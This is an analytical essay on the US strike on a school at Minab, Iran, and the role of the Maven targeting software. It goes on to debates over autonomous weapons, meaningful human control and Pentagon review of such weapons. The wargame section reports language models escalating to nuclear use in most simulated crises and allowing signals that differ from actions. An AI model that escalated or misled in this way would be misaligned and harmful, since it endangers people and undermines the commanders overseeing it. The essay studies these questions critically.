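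No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine. A review might have missed the error, but it would have had a fair chance of catching it, because these teams map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, and someone looking for schools near the compound could have found this one online.

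Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and investigators could not establish why. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

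This is an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The staff may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current, although nobody had set Maven up to check. A display could have prevented that misunderstanding by showing the date a person last confirmed each building's use.

### Whether AI was to blame

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article, reports that former military officials blamed people. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer, had no inside knowledge of the strike but told Military Times that it was almost certainly an attack on coordinates someone had supplied. The evidence gives them considerable support. Nobody has shown that Claude or an image classifier misidentified the school as a naval base, and a staff working with paper maps could have attacked the school by relying on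 the same outdated entry. Crootof compares Minab with two mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, and holds the Pentagon responsible for a preventable error.

This defence of the software is incomplete because Maven made it practical to process more than 1,000 targets on that schedule, and some staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. With a slower tool, commanders might have had to shorten the list or postpone part of it. Using Maven did not make the mistake unavoidable, however, because commanders could have given the reviewers more time.

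### Official findings, leaks and the UN mission

Three sets of claims about Minab have very different standing. The US government has said little on the record, anonymous officials have described the inquiry, and the UN mission has published its own conclusions.

| Question | US government, on the record | Officials describing the inquiry | UN mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit the school? | Has not accepted responsibility | The United States | Reasonable grounds to believe it was the United States |
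| Was the building the intended target? | No published finding | Yes, under an outdated label | Yes |
| What went wrong? | No published finding | Old intelligence, a compressed schedule, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI | Failure to verify the target, and recklessness |
| Was it lawful? | Says the United States does not target civilians | No conclusion reported | Reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime |

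Hegseth announced the inquiry in March and said a general from outside Central Command would lead it. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

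Cohen also found that by early July commanders had still not ordered the third stage of the strike's damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The military had completed the first two stages within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had also restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

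In its September report, the UN mission ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring compound, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and State Department rejected the report. The report is not legally binding, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction.

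The mission also says that the United States relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg emphasised the old database label instead. Both explanations could be true, since a report about a commander would seem more credible if the building was already listed as military. But they call for different remedies. Updating the database would have corrected the label, while the report about the commander would have needed a second source.

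### Changes at Central Command

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing a planned target before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

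An automated check of this kind could be well worth using. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated labels, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5 percent of the rest. Analysts would then have about 58 flags to investigate, which would take under ten hours at ten minutes each. However, two outdated labels would remain, and staff might examine them less carefully because the software had not flagged them.

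Maven still cannot correct the main database. If it flags an outdated entry and an analyst removes that target from one plan, the target can reappear in the next plan unless someone also corrects the database entry.

There is also little evidence that more AI makes targeting safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, but the software may not have caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

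### The time needed to review a thousand targets

A day has 86,400 seconds, so a staff that reviews 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one after another, has about 86 seconds for each. Several review cells can work in parallel. If *c* cells work for *T* hours on *N* targets,

time per target = *cT* / *N*

| Arrangement, for 1,000 targets | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One cell, 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Ten cells, 24 hours | 14 minutes |
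| Ten cells, 72 hours | 43 minutes |
| Ten civilian-harm staff working separately, three 12-hour days | 22 minutes |
| One civilian-harm officer, three 12-hour days | 2 minutes |

None of these figures measures what happened before the attack on Iran. The number of review cells is not public, and many targets had been prepared long beforehand. The Minab site had been in the database for years. In Mail.ru's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times article, Utrecht University researcher Jessica Dorsey also says that many targets in the wider campaign had been prepared long in advance, though she does not rule out that AI generated some quickly. She compares the pace with the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, where the US-led coalition took six months to hit about 2,000 targets. In Iran, US forces made that many strikes in four days, about 45 times as fast.

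Preparing targets early gives analysts more time, but the targets may change in the meantime. The reviewer of an old entry therefore has to find out whether anything has changed since the original analyst identified the building as military. This requires a recent image and a source other than the original record.

If this takes a cell an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets in three days would need 14 cells working around the clock. With three people in each cell and three shifts a day, that is 126 people, fewer than the Pentagon once had working on civilian harm. Staff could reduce the work by sorting the list. If only 100 of the targets are close to homes, schools or hospitals, ten cells could spend more than two hours on each in a single day. The sorting would have to use current maps, because the military's record of Minab did not show a school.

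Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force cannot create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse a failure to take precautions. Commanders can answer that surprise protects their own people, since any missile launcher left intact on the first day may fire on the second. That is a good reason to strike launchers quickly, since they move. It is a weaker reason to rush a strike on a fixed building, although the enemy's officers may leave while the staff waits. Commanders could have attacked the launchers first and delayed strikes on any building whose use nobody had recently confirmed.

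### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved its revised targeting manual within about two months of the strike and did not publish it. According to the Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, the manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future of targeting covers AI that initiates actions while people monitor it.

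Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the chapter, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. Both leave important terms undefined. Initiating an action could mean ordering a new satellite picture of a building or launching a missile at it. An AI that ordered a new picture for every target record more than a year old would improve supervision. The official did not say which decisions count as critical, and at Minab the decision to accept an old label may not have seemed critical to anyone.

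The manual suggests that AI could confirm information by comparing data from several platforms. This would help if the platforms observed the site separately. If three of them had copied their label from the same database, their agreement would not confirm that the label was correct.

The manual also includes new material on reducing civilian harm. An appendix warns that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and the manual makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but provides none. On the day Bloomberg published its article, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, and its chief AI officer promised to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

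### Language models in wargames

Maven's language model ranks targets and drafts documents. Commanders may also be tempted to ask such a model what to do next. Researchers have used wargames to study the strategic choices that models make.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although some reduced their level of violence.

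GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more in games with a known final turn. This is worrying for a staff that turns to a model because time is short.

The 95 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons in a real headquarters. Payne designed the games as nuclear crises and included no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three models. The models also played leaders, not advisers whom a commander could overrule.

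*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an older study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did include people. It had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and ran the same scenario with language models. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the experts but differed on particular actions, and some models were more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion among team members, the simulated members agreed far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. A commander who asks a model of that generation to argue both sides may therefore get much less disagreement than from a human staff.

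Neither study measured whether a model's advice makes a commander's decisions better or worse. To find out, researchers could give half the teams an AI adviser that is occasionally wrong.

### Signs that review has become a formality

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, a researcher in international law, argues that some targeting software reduces human approval to a "nominal input". Villar accepts software that presents information and leaves people to work out what is a lawful target, but objects to software that produces a finished target profile, because the reviewer then lacks the context needed to judge it. A reviewer who can open the original images and has time to study them may still have that context. An outside inspector can check whether reviewers open and study the images.

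The rate at which reviewers reject the AI's proposals is one indicator of how well they are supervising it. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, they should reject about 5 in every 1,000, and the chance that they would reject none is under 1 percent. A staff that has approved 1,000 proposals in a row is therefore either receiving remarkably good proposals or not really reviewing them. A high rejection rate does not prove that review is good either, since reviewers may be rejecting sound proposals. Planting a few false targets in an exercise would show whether reviewers catch errors.

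The software's logs can show whether reviewers usually approve a target without opening the image behind it, or in less time than the image takes to load. If they do, they cannot have checked the label. The logs may also show that reviewers spend less time on each target whenever the list gets longer. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets, and under such pressure a reviewer who takes an hour over one building looks like an obstacle.

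An inspector should also ask each person in the chain which facts they personally verified. At Minab, the analysts, lawyers and commanders might all have answered that someone else, or Maven, had confirmed what the building was. If nobody can name the person who last checked a target, it should come off the list until someone checks it. That rule works only if a fairly junior officer can remove a target without justifying the delay to a commander who wants a thousand targets by morning.

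## Whether a more accurate machine still needs human control

Suppose an armed force has a weapon that finds and attacks vehicles by itself. Two of every 100 strikes it makes hit something it should not have attacked. Trained crews doing the same job with the same information make that mistake in 4 of every 100 strikes, and the tests were thorough enough that nobody disputes either figure. Over 1,000 strikes, leaving the decision to the machine would prevent 20 wrongful attacks. Anyone who would still give the decision to the crews has to explain what justifies 20 more wrongful attacks.

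One possible explanation is that both figures are rates per strike, and a fast weapon gives commanders more chances to strike. If the crews would make 1,000 strikes in a campaign and the machine makes 3,000, the crews would cause 40 wrongful attacks and the machine 60. The machine causes more wrongful attacks than the crews once it strikes more than twice as often. The arguments below assume that the number of strikes stays the same.

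### The instrumental view

On the instrumental view, human control matters only as far as it improves results:

1. The purpose of controlling weapons is to prevent wrongful and needless deaths.
2. The machine causes fewer of these deaths than people do.
3. The machine should therefore choose the targets.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is a prominent defender of this view. According to *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), he thinks an armed force may use autonomous weapons as long as fewer people die than if human soldiers did the fighting. Some opponents accept part of this. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and agrees that machines might avoid mistakes and atrocities that soldiers commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge.

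In *Moral Predators*, a 2010 article mainly about remotely piloted aircraft, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that it is wrong to order people to take deadly risks for no good reason. He concluded that a force has a duty to avoid putting a pilot in danger if it can do the same job just as well without doing so. The same reasoning applies to a weapon that needs no crew nearby.

In the example, the machine is better for both civilians and soldiers. The choice is harder if the machine gets 5 strikes in 100 wrong but keeps ten pilots out of danger. Simpson and Müller reject using the machine in that case, because they think a force must not protect its own soldiers by increasing the risk to the other side's civilians.

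They also deny that saving more lives overall is always enough. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the other million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but the million can reasonably object that it makes everyone else safer by putting them in greater danger.

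The more accurate machine could have the same fault. Suppose 4 of the crews' 40 wrongful strikes would hit farmers, compared with 15 of the machine's 20, because the machine often mistakes tractors for tanks. The machine would almost quadruple the risk to farmers even though it halved the total number of wrongful strikes. Wood (2026), who defends some uses of fully autonomous weapons, suggests keeping a weapon with this weakness away from farmland or using it only at night, when few farmers are out.

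Simpson and Müller set two conditions for using an autonomous weapon. It must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. A machine that makes 2 wrongful strikes in 100, compared with 4 for humans, can meet the first condition but may fail the second. If a reviewer could catch 40 percent of the machine's wrongful strikes, as in the earlier example, the rate would fall to 1.2 in 100. The force would need a good reason to do without the reviewer, such as a missile due to arrive in seconds. The instrumental view can therefore support human control wherever review does more good than harm.

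### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, but Sparrow could find nobody to charge for the machine's attack. His argument runs as follows:

1. A force may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
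2. When a truly autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, nobody can fairly answer for it.
3. No force may use such a weapon.

Sparrow defends the first premise partly as a matter of respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. And if courts could not identify who was responsible for war crimes, they could not prosecute anyone, and armies would probably behave worse.

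For the second premise, he considers three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they cannot predict everything a system will do once it learns from experience. The commanding officer ordered the launch but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, but then its life would matter too, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would not solve the moral problem.

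Sparrow compares these machines with child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller think this comparison undermines his second premise. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is clearly responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. An adult who lets a learner drive off alone is also negligent. By the same reasoning, a commander who releases a machine that is unfit to choose targets is responsible for what it hits.

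That is a good answer, but it may not be necessary for the machine in the example. Sparrow was writing about machines that form and revise their own aims. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. A classifier that mistakes a tractor for a tank is much more like a stray shell than a child soldier.

Simpson and Müller find a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to the proper standard and it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, people may die without anyone being to blame. Suppose the lowest achievable rate of wrongful strikes is 2 in 100. Regulators set that as the limit, engineers meet it and the commander follows the rules. On their account, nobody is to blame for the two strikes, though the government may still owe the victims compensation.

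Investigators would then have to judge the weapon by its overall record, as regulators judge a drug by how often it causes a side effect. If a weapon's true error rate is 2 percent, about one in 20 sets of 100 strikes will still include five or more wrongful ones. Investigators might therefore need data from several hundred strikes to tell whether a high error count is due to the weapon or to chance, and collecting it could take a long time.

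Sparrow objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, though he accepts that accidents happen in war. He could reply that a victim's family deserves a better explanation than an acceptable error rate, but crews also make honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment. Keeping the crews in charge only so that someone can answer for each death would mean accepting 40 wrongful strikes instead of 20.

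Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. A general who signs for a weapon after seeing its test results could hardly call it unfair to be blamed later, and would have a strong reason to read those results carefully. The signature would not show why the machine hit a particular house, so the force would also have to keep records that could.

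### The argument from dignity

Heyns, a law professor and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, asks first whether machines can select targets properly and then whether they should have the power of life and death. To answer the first question, he suggests having experts compare the results of machine and human targeting. A machine would pass if it consistently did at least as well as people. Heyns would still forbid it to use force against people without meaningful human control, even if it could save many lives.

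Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that nobody may let a machine start using lethal force unless people have determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. The shared argument is roughly this:

1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if a person has considered whether that death is justified.
2. When a machine selects its own targets, nobody has considered this.
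3. Such killings are therefore wrong, however few mistakes the machine makes.

This argument has an advantage over Sparrow's because it applies to all 100 strikes. A lower error rate helps people whom the crews would have hit by mistake but not enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, and any complaint those soldiers have would be about how they die.

The first premise is hard to reconcile with weapons that most people accept. A gun crew that shells a wood kills soldiers whom nobody has seen or considered individually. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued that autonomous weapons differ because they fail to respect enemy fighters or even show them disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply in the same journal, called that difference illusory. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that other writers have also criticised opponents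 of these weapons for relying on dignity.

Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to autonomous weapons, as they did to artillery and supermarket self-checkouts. The self-checkout comparison is weak, because shoppers who dislike the machine can usually find a cashier. Getting used to a practice also does not make it right. But they have a point that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. They also concede that if the horror of being hunted by a robot were strong and widespread enough, it might be better for everyone to give up the technology.

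Asaro and Heyns can reply to the artillery objection that someone has at least judged that wood at that time. If a machine spends hours searching a town for people who look like fighters, it may kill someone in a situation that nobody considered. This difference is real, but it is one of degree and shrinks as commanders restrict the area, time and type of target. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that pick out individual people where civilians live, and much weaker against weapons that attack missiles or uncrewed boats. Weapons that attack tanks fall somewhere between, since the software looks for a vehicle but the crew inside may die.

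Anyone making this argument also has to justify the additional wrongful strikes, which in the example would be 20 more in every 1,000 if people made the decision. A farmer killed because a tired gunner misread a screen has received little more consideration than one killed because a classifier misidentified a tractor.

### The judgments that the law requires

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian property. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a weapon or time that puts fewer civilians at risk. Asaro thinks these principles implicitly require human judgment. His reasoning can be set out like this:

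1. The law requires certain judgments before an attack.
2. Only people can make them, and they must do so separately for each use of lethal force.
3. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person making those judgments is unlawful, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people.

Testers can easily count how often the machine mistakes a tractor for a tank. It is much harder to count how often it correctly identifies a tank but should have held fire because families were sheltering beside it. Suppose that in the example this happens in another 3 strikes out of 100, and that the crews would have held fire every time. The machine then makes 5 unlawful strikes in 100, while the crews still make 4. Anyone who quotes the machine's error rate should therefore say which errors it includes.

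Asaro's argument is questionable where it requires a separate judgment each time. Wood points out that a grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, so whoever throws it has to decide beforehand whether to use it there. A commander can do the same with an autonomous weapon by choosing a suitable place and time. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to understand reasons, and that the legal term "attack" can cover a larger operation with several strikes.

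Wood also warns that requiring direct human control over each attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces have relied on for decades. Asaro could probably exempt a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles, because his main concern is machines that kill people. A drone that hunts tanks would be harder to exempt.

But a commander's advance judgment can become outdated. Suppose the commander launches the weapon at dawn to stop tanks from reaching a bridge, and engineers blow up the bridge a few hours later. Destroying a tank is now worth less, so a risk to nearby civilians that was acceptable at dawn may be excessive. The machine cannot take this into account unless someone updates its instructions. The legal argument therefore supports short missions, small areas and a way to recall the weapon, but it does not show that a person must approve every strike in an empty stretch of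 sea.

### Tracking and tracing

Many of these disputes end with a demand for meaningful human control, so the definition of that term matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one of the most detailed definitions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They too argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may just press a button whenever a light comes on.

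Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may know that they ought to run into the street to help an injured person, yet find it extremely hard. If they do not help, the failure comes from their own mind, but the process behind it does not respond properly to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the people and machines behind an attack, taken together, respond to reasons better than this.

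They call their first condition tracking. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that it behaves differently if the facts change. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed excellent until researchers found that it was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would therefore have labelled any husky in snow a wolf.

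The machine in the example could have the same fault. If all the enemy tanks in the tests stood under trees, it might have learned to look for large objects under trees. It would be right 98 times in 100 in those tests, but it would mistake a combine harvester parked under a tree for a tank. Even a machine that recognises tanks can fail the tracking condition. If the commander wants to destroy enemy tanks but spare crews who surrender, the machine must be able to recognise a surrender, or someone must be able to stop it.

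The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who properly understands its abilities and the moral importance of using it. That person need not be present during the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon without finding out what it can recognise may be responsible for an attack hours later.

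The next table applies both conditions to the example. The reviewer in the last row catches 40 percent of the machine's mistakes.

| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes per 100 proposed | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained crews choose the targets | 4 | Mostly met, since crews can notice a surrender | Met |
| Machine alone over empty sea, released by a commander who knows its limits | 2 | Largely met, since few reasons to hold fire are likely to arise | Met |
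| Machine alone over a town, released by a commander who knows only its average error rate | 2 if the tests included similar towns | Not met | Not met unless someone else understands it |
| Machine proposes, and an officer approves everything within seconds | 2 | Not met | Not met by the officer |
| Machine proposes, and an informed officer has time to check | 1.2 | Met for whatever the officer can see | Met |

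By these standards, a commander who carefully sets limits on an unsupervised weapon can have more control than an officer who hurriedly approves each strike. The crews meet both conditions but cause the most wrongful strikes. Control is therefore different from accuracy, because people can exercise real control and still make terrible mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for bad ends.

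According to Wood, they conclude that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. Wood replies that this demands too much. A thermostat cannot detect that a sick colleague is coming to visit and needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it and is at fault for forgetting to turn up the heating.

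Wood is right that a tool can be under control without understanding anything. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators and displays as part of the system, and the reasons it must respond to can come from designers or lawmakers as well as operators. Careful limits set by a commander can therefore supply some of the responsiveness that the machine lacks. Where nobody is likely to surrender and no civilians are present, the two accounts may lead to the same conclusion. They differ about using the weapon in a town, where its inability to respond to surrender or a passing bus leaves too much for the commander to foresee.

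### Criticisms of the phrase and proposed replacements

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that "meaningful" is too vague to be useful. Some people take it to mean keeping a hand on the trigger, while others think it is enough that an engineer wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. The machine in the example could not act alone under the first reading, but might be allowed to do almost anything under the second.

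Some campaign groups demand human control over each individual attack. Wood objects to this strict reading, calling it a "ban in disguise" on weapons that operate without supervision. A ban may be justified, but its supporters should argue for it openly, since people who agree to "control" may not realise they are accepting a ban.

Holland Michel also thinks the phrase focuses on the wrong thing, because an operator can have a kill switch and never think about using it. He proposes "mindful human control", under which the operator is attentive, knows when they are tired or biased, and judges each case deliberately. A display could support this by making the operator check other sources for signs of civilians before approving a strike.

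This proposal identifies what is wrong with an officer who approves everything within seconds, but it is less helpful when the machine is more accurate. If full attention reduces the crews' error rate from 4 in 100 to 3, the machine still makes fewer errors. Holland Michel says a mindful act cannot be rushed, so a ship's crew facing five missiles could be mindful only when deciding whether to switch on the automatic defences.

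Just Security instead describes people building their judgment into a weapon throughout its life. Designers choose the training data and decide what the display shows, preferably with legal advisers involved from the start. Commanders arrange training and decide where the weapon may operate, and operators guide it, watch it and stop it. On this view, operators may have less control than anyone else in the chain.

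This is a practical way to trace mistakes. Suppose one of the machine's two wrongful strikes happened because its training data contained no local tractors, and the other because a commander extended the mission into market hours. The designers should fix the first problem and the commander should fix the second. A more attentive operator might not have prevented either strike. When many people share responsibility, each may assume that someone else checked, so every important judgment needs a named person responsible for it.

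In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a fictional rescue. A commander tells an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable way round adds 7 percent. The vehicle cannot reach the commander by radio but takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

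That seems sensible for an ambulance. But if a weapon left its assigned area to carry out what its software calculated to be the commander's intent, it might attack a place that nobody had checked for civilians. Commanders would have to separate limits that a machine may exceed, such as travel time, from those it may never exceed, such as the boundary of a strike zone. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit as a whole accountable through its existing rules and chain of command. Sparrow would probably want to know which person in the unit was responsible.

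Wood draws a more useful distinction between systems that extend a person's will and systems onto which people offload it. A commander who orders an attack on every armoured vehicle in one grid square, knowing what the weapon can and cannot recognise, is using it to carry out a decision. An analyst who accepts whatever a targeting program recommends has in effect stopped deciding, even though a person approves every strike. The same software can be used either way, so an inspector would have to watch how people use it. Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning during a mission, because the weapons' behaviour may change after the commander has set the limits.

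### Blaming the nearest person

An officer who approves everything may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built or bought it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, in which attention centred on the pilots' mistakes, though the automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

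A force that responded to Sparrow by assigning an officer to approve every strike could easily make that officer responsible for strikes the officer did not really control. Suppose the officer has ten seconds per target and sees only the machine's label. The officer approves 100 strikes, two of them wrongful, and investigators find the officer's name on both. The force can say who was responsible, but the officer could not have known that either target was wrong. Sparrow warned that it would be unjust to blame officers for what they cannot control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal charges in such cases may fail, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

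Holland Michel suggests that investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and acted deliberately, which carries a similar risk. The question is reasonable when the user had good information and enough time. But psychologists would expect an operator's mind to wander in the tenth hour of watching a machine that almost never errs, and whoever scheduled the shift deserves some of the blame for the lapse.

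Investigators could compare the officer with 20 equally trained officers, giving them the same display, the same ten seconds and a similar mixture of right and wrong targets. If 18 approve the mistaken strike, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job, but if 18 reject it, the officer is more to blame. The test would have to reproduce the officer's fatigue and workload, because a rested volunteer who knows that something is wrong will look much harder.

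Operators also have duties. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots should check beforehand whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do, or have someone check it for them. An officer who knows that ten seconds is too short should report it. Responsibility then passes to the superior who received the report, provided that the officer could report the problem without risking their career.

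Letting every operator blame the machine would be equally wrong. An officer who approves a strike on a school bus is responsible for that decision if they had a clear picture of the bus, two minutes to study it and the authority to cancel the strike, even if the software labelled the bus a troop carrier and had been right the previous 98 times.

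## Who may approve, limit or forbid a deployment

Before an officer decides whether to approve a strike, other people have already decided that the weapon may be in service and what it may attack. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials make most of those decisions. The president, Congress, other governments and the companies that supply the software can also set limits, or at least try to.

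Suppose the US Army wants a new tank-hunting drone called the Bittern. A brigade would launch it into a square five kilometres on each side. Normally an operator would watch the video, pick a tank and let the drone attack it. If jamming cut the radio link, the drone would search the square for up to 40 minutes and attack any tank it recognised.

### Which weapons need senior review

Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, three senior officials would have to approve the Bittern before formal development and again before fielding. Its mode for operating when radios are jammed makes it an autonomous weapon, even if brigades expect to use that mode rarely. The drone might need no senior review if it had a different design or job.

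| Version of the drone | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only the tank an operator picked | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no other mode |
| Can also search for tanks by itself | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Searches by itself while an operator watches and can call it off | Yes | Supervision exempts only certain defensive weapons |
| Rams drones that attack a staffed base in a swarm, under supervision | No | Exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles |
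| Attacks soldiers climbing the base's fence | Yes | That exemption covers equipment, not people |
| Protects an uncrewed boat from enemy drones, under supervision | No | Exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Jams the radios of enemy drones | No | Exemption for non-lethal force without physical impact, used against equipment |

Most of the exemptions make sense for weapons like the Phalanx, whose crews may have no time to approve each shot. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and Pentagon guidance is supposed to require officials to record why the exemption applies.

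One exemption from senior review is surprisingly broad. For bases and crewed vehicles, it covers only sudden or massed attacks, but it has no such condition for uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A supervised gun on a robot boat could apparently fire at a small craft it classified as a threat without having gone through senior review, although people might be aboard.

Commanders may not extend an exemption to uses it does not cover. The swarm-ramming drones, for example, would need approval before a base commander could send them out to hunt trucks, although their original design did not require it. The directive also does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or systems that are not weapons, so the software that recommends where a brigade should send its Bitterns would not need review.

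### What the reviewers ask

Three officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, so any one of them can stop it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports them.

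| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | The service has demonstrated that equipment, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Time and area | The drone will stay within limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the danger | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
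| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered realistic conditions, and engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and a display they can readily understand |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary review | Completed review |

Before development, the Army could present drawings of the Bittern and a plan for testing it. The reviewers might ask what the drone would do if the enemy faked its satellite signals and led it out of its square. Before fielding, the Army would have to show that ordinary soldiers can set the square correctly and that the drone performs well against an enemy who uses decoys.

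The later list oddly has no separate item on risk to non-targets, even though only at that stage would the Army have test data on how often the Bittern mistakes tractors for tanks. A careful reviewer would still raise the problem under testing or law, but the directive does not require a specific finding on it.

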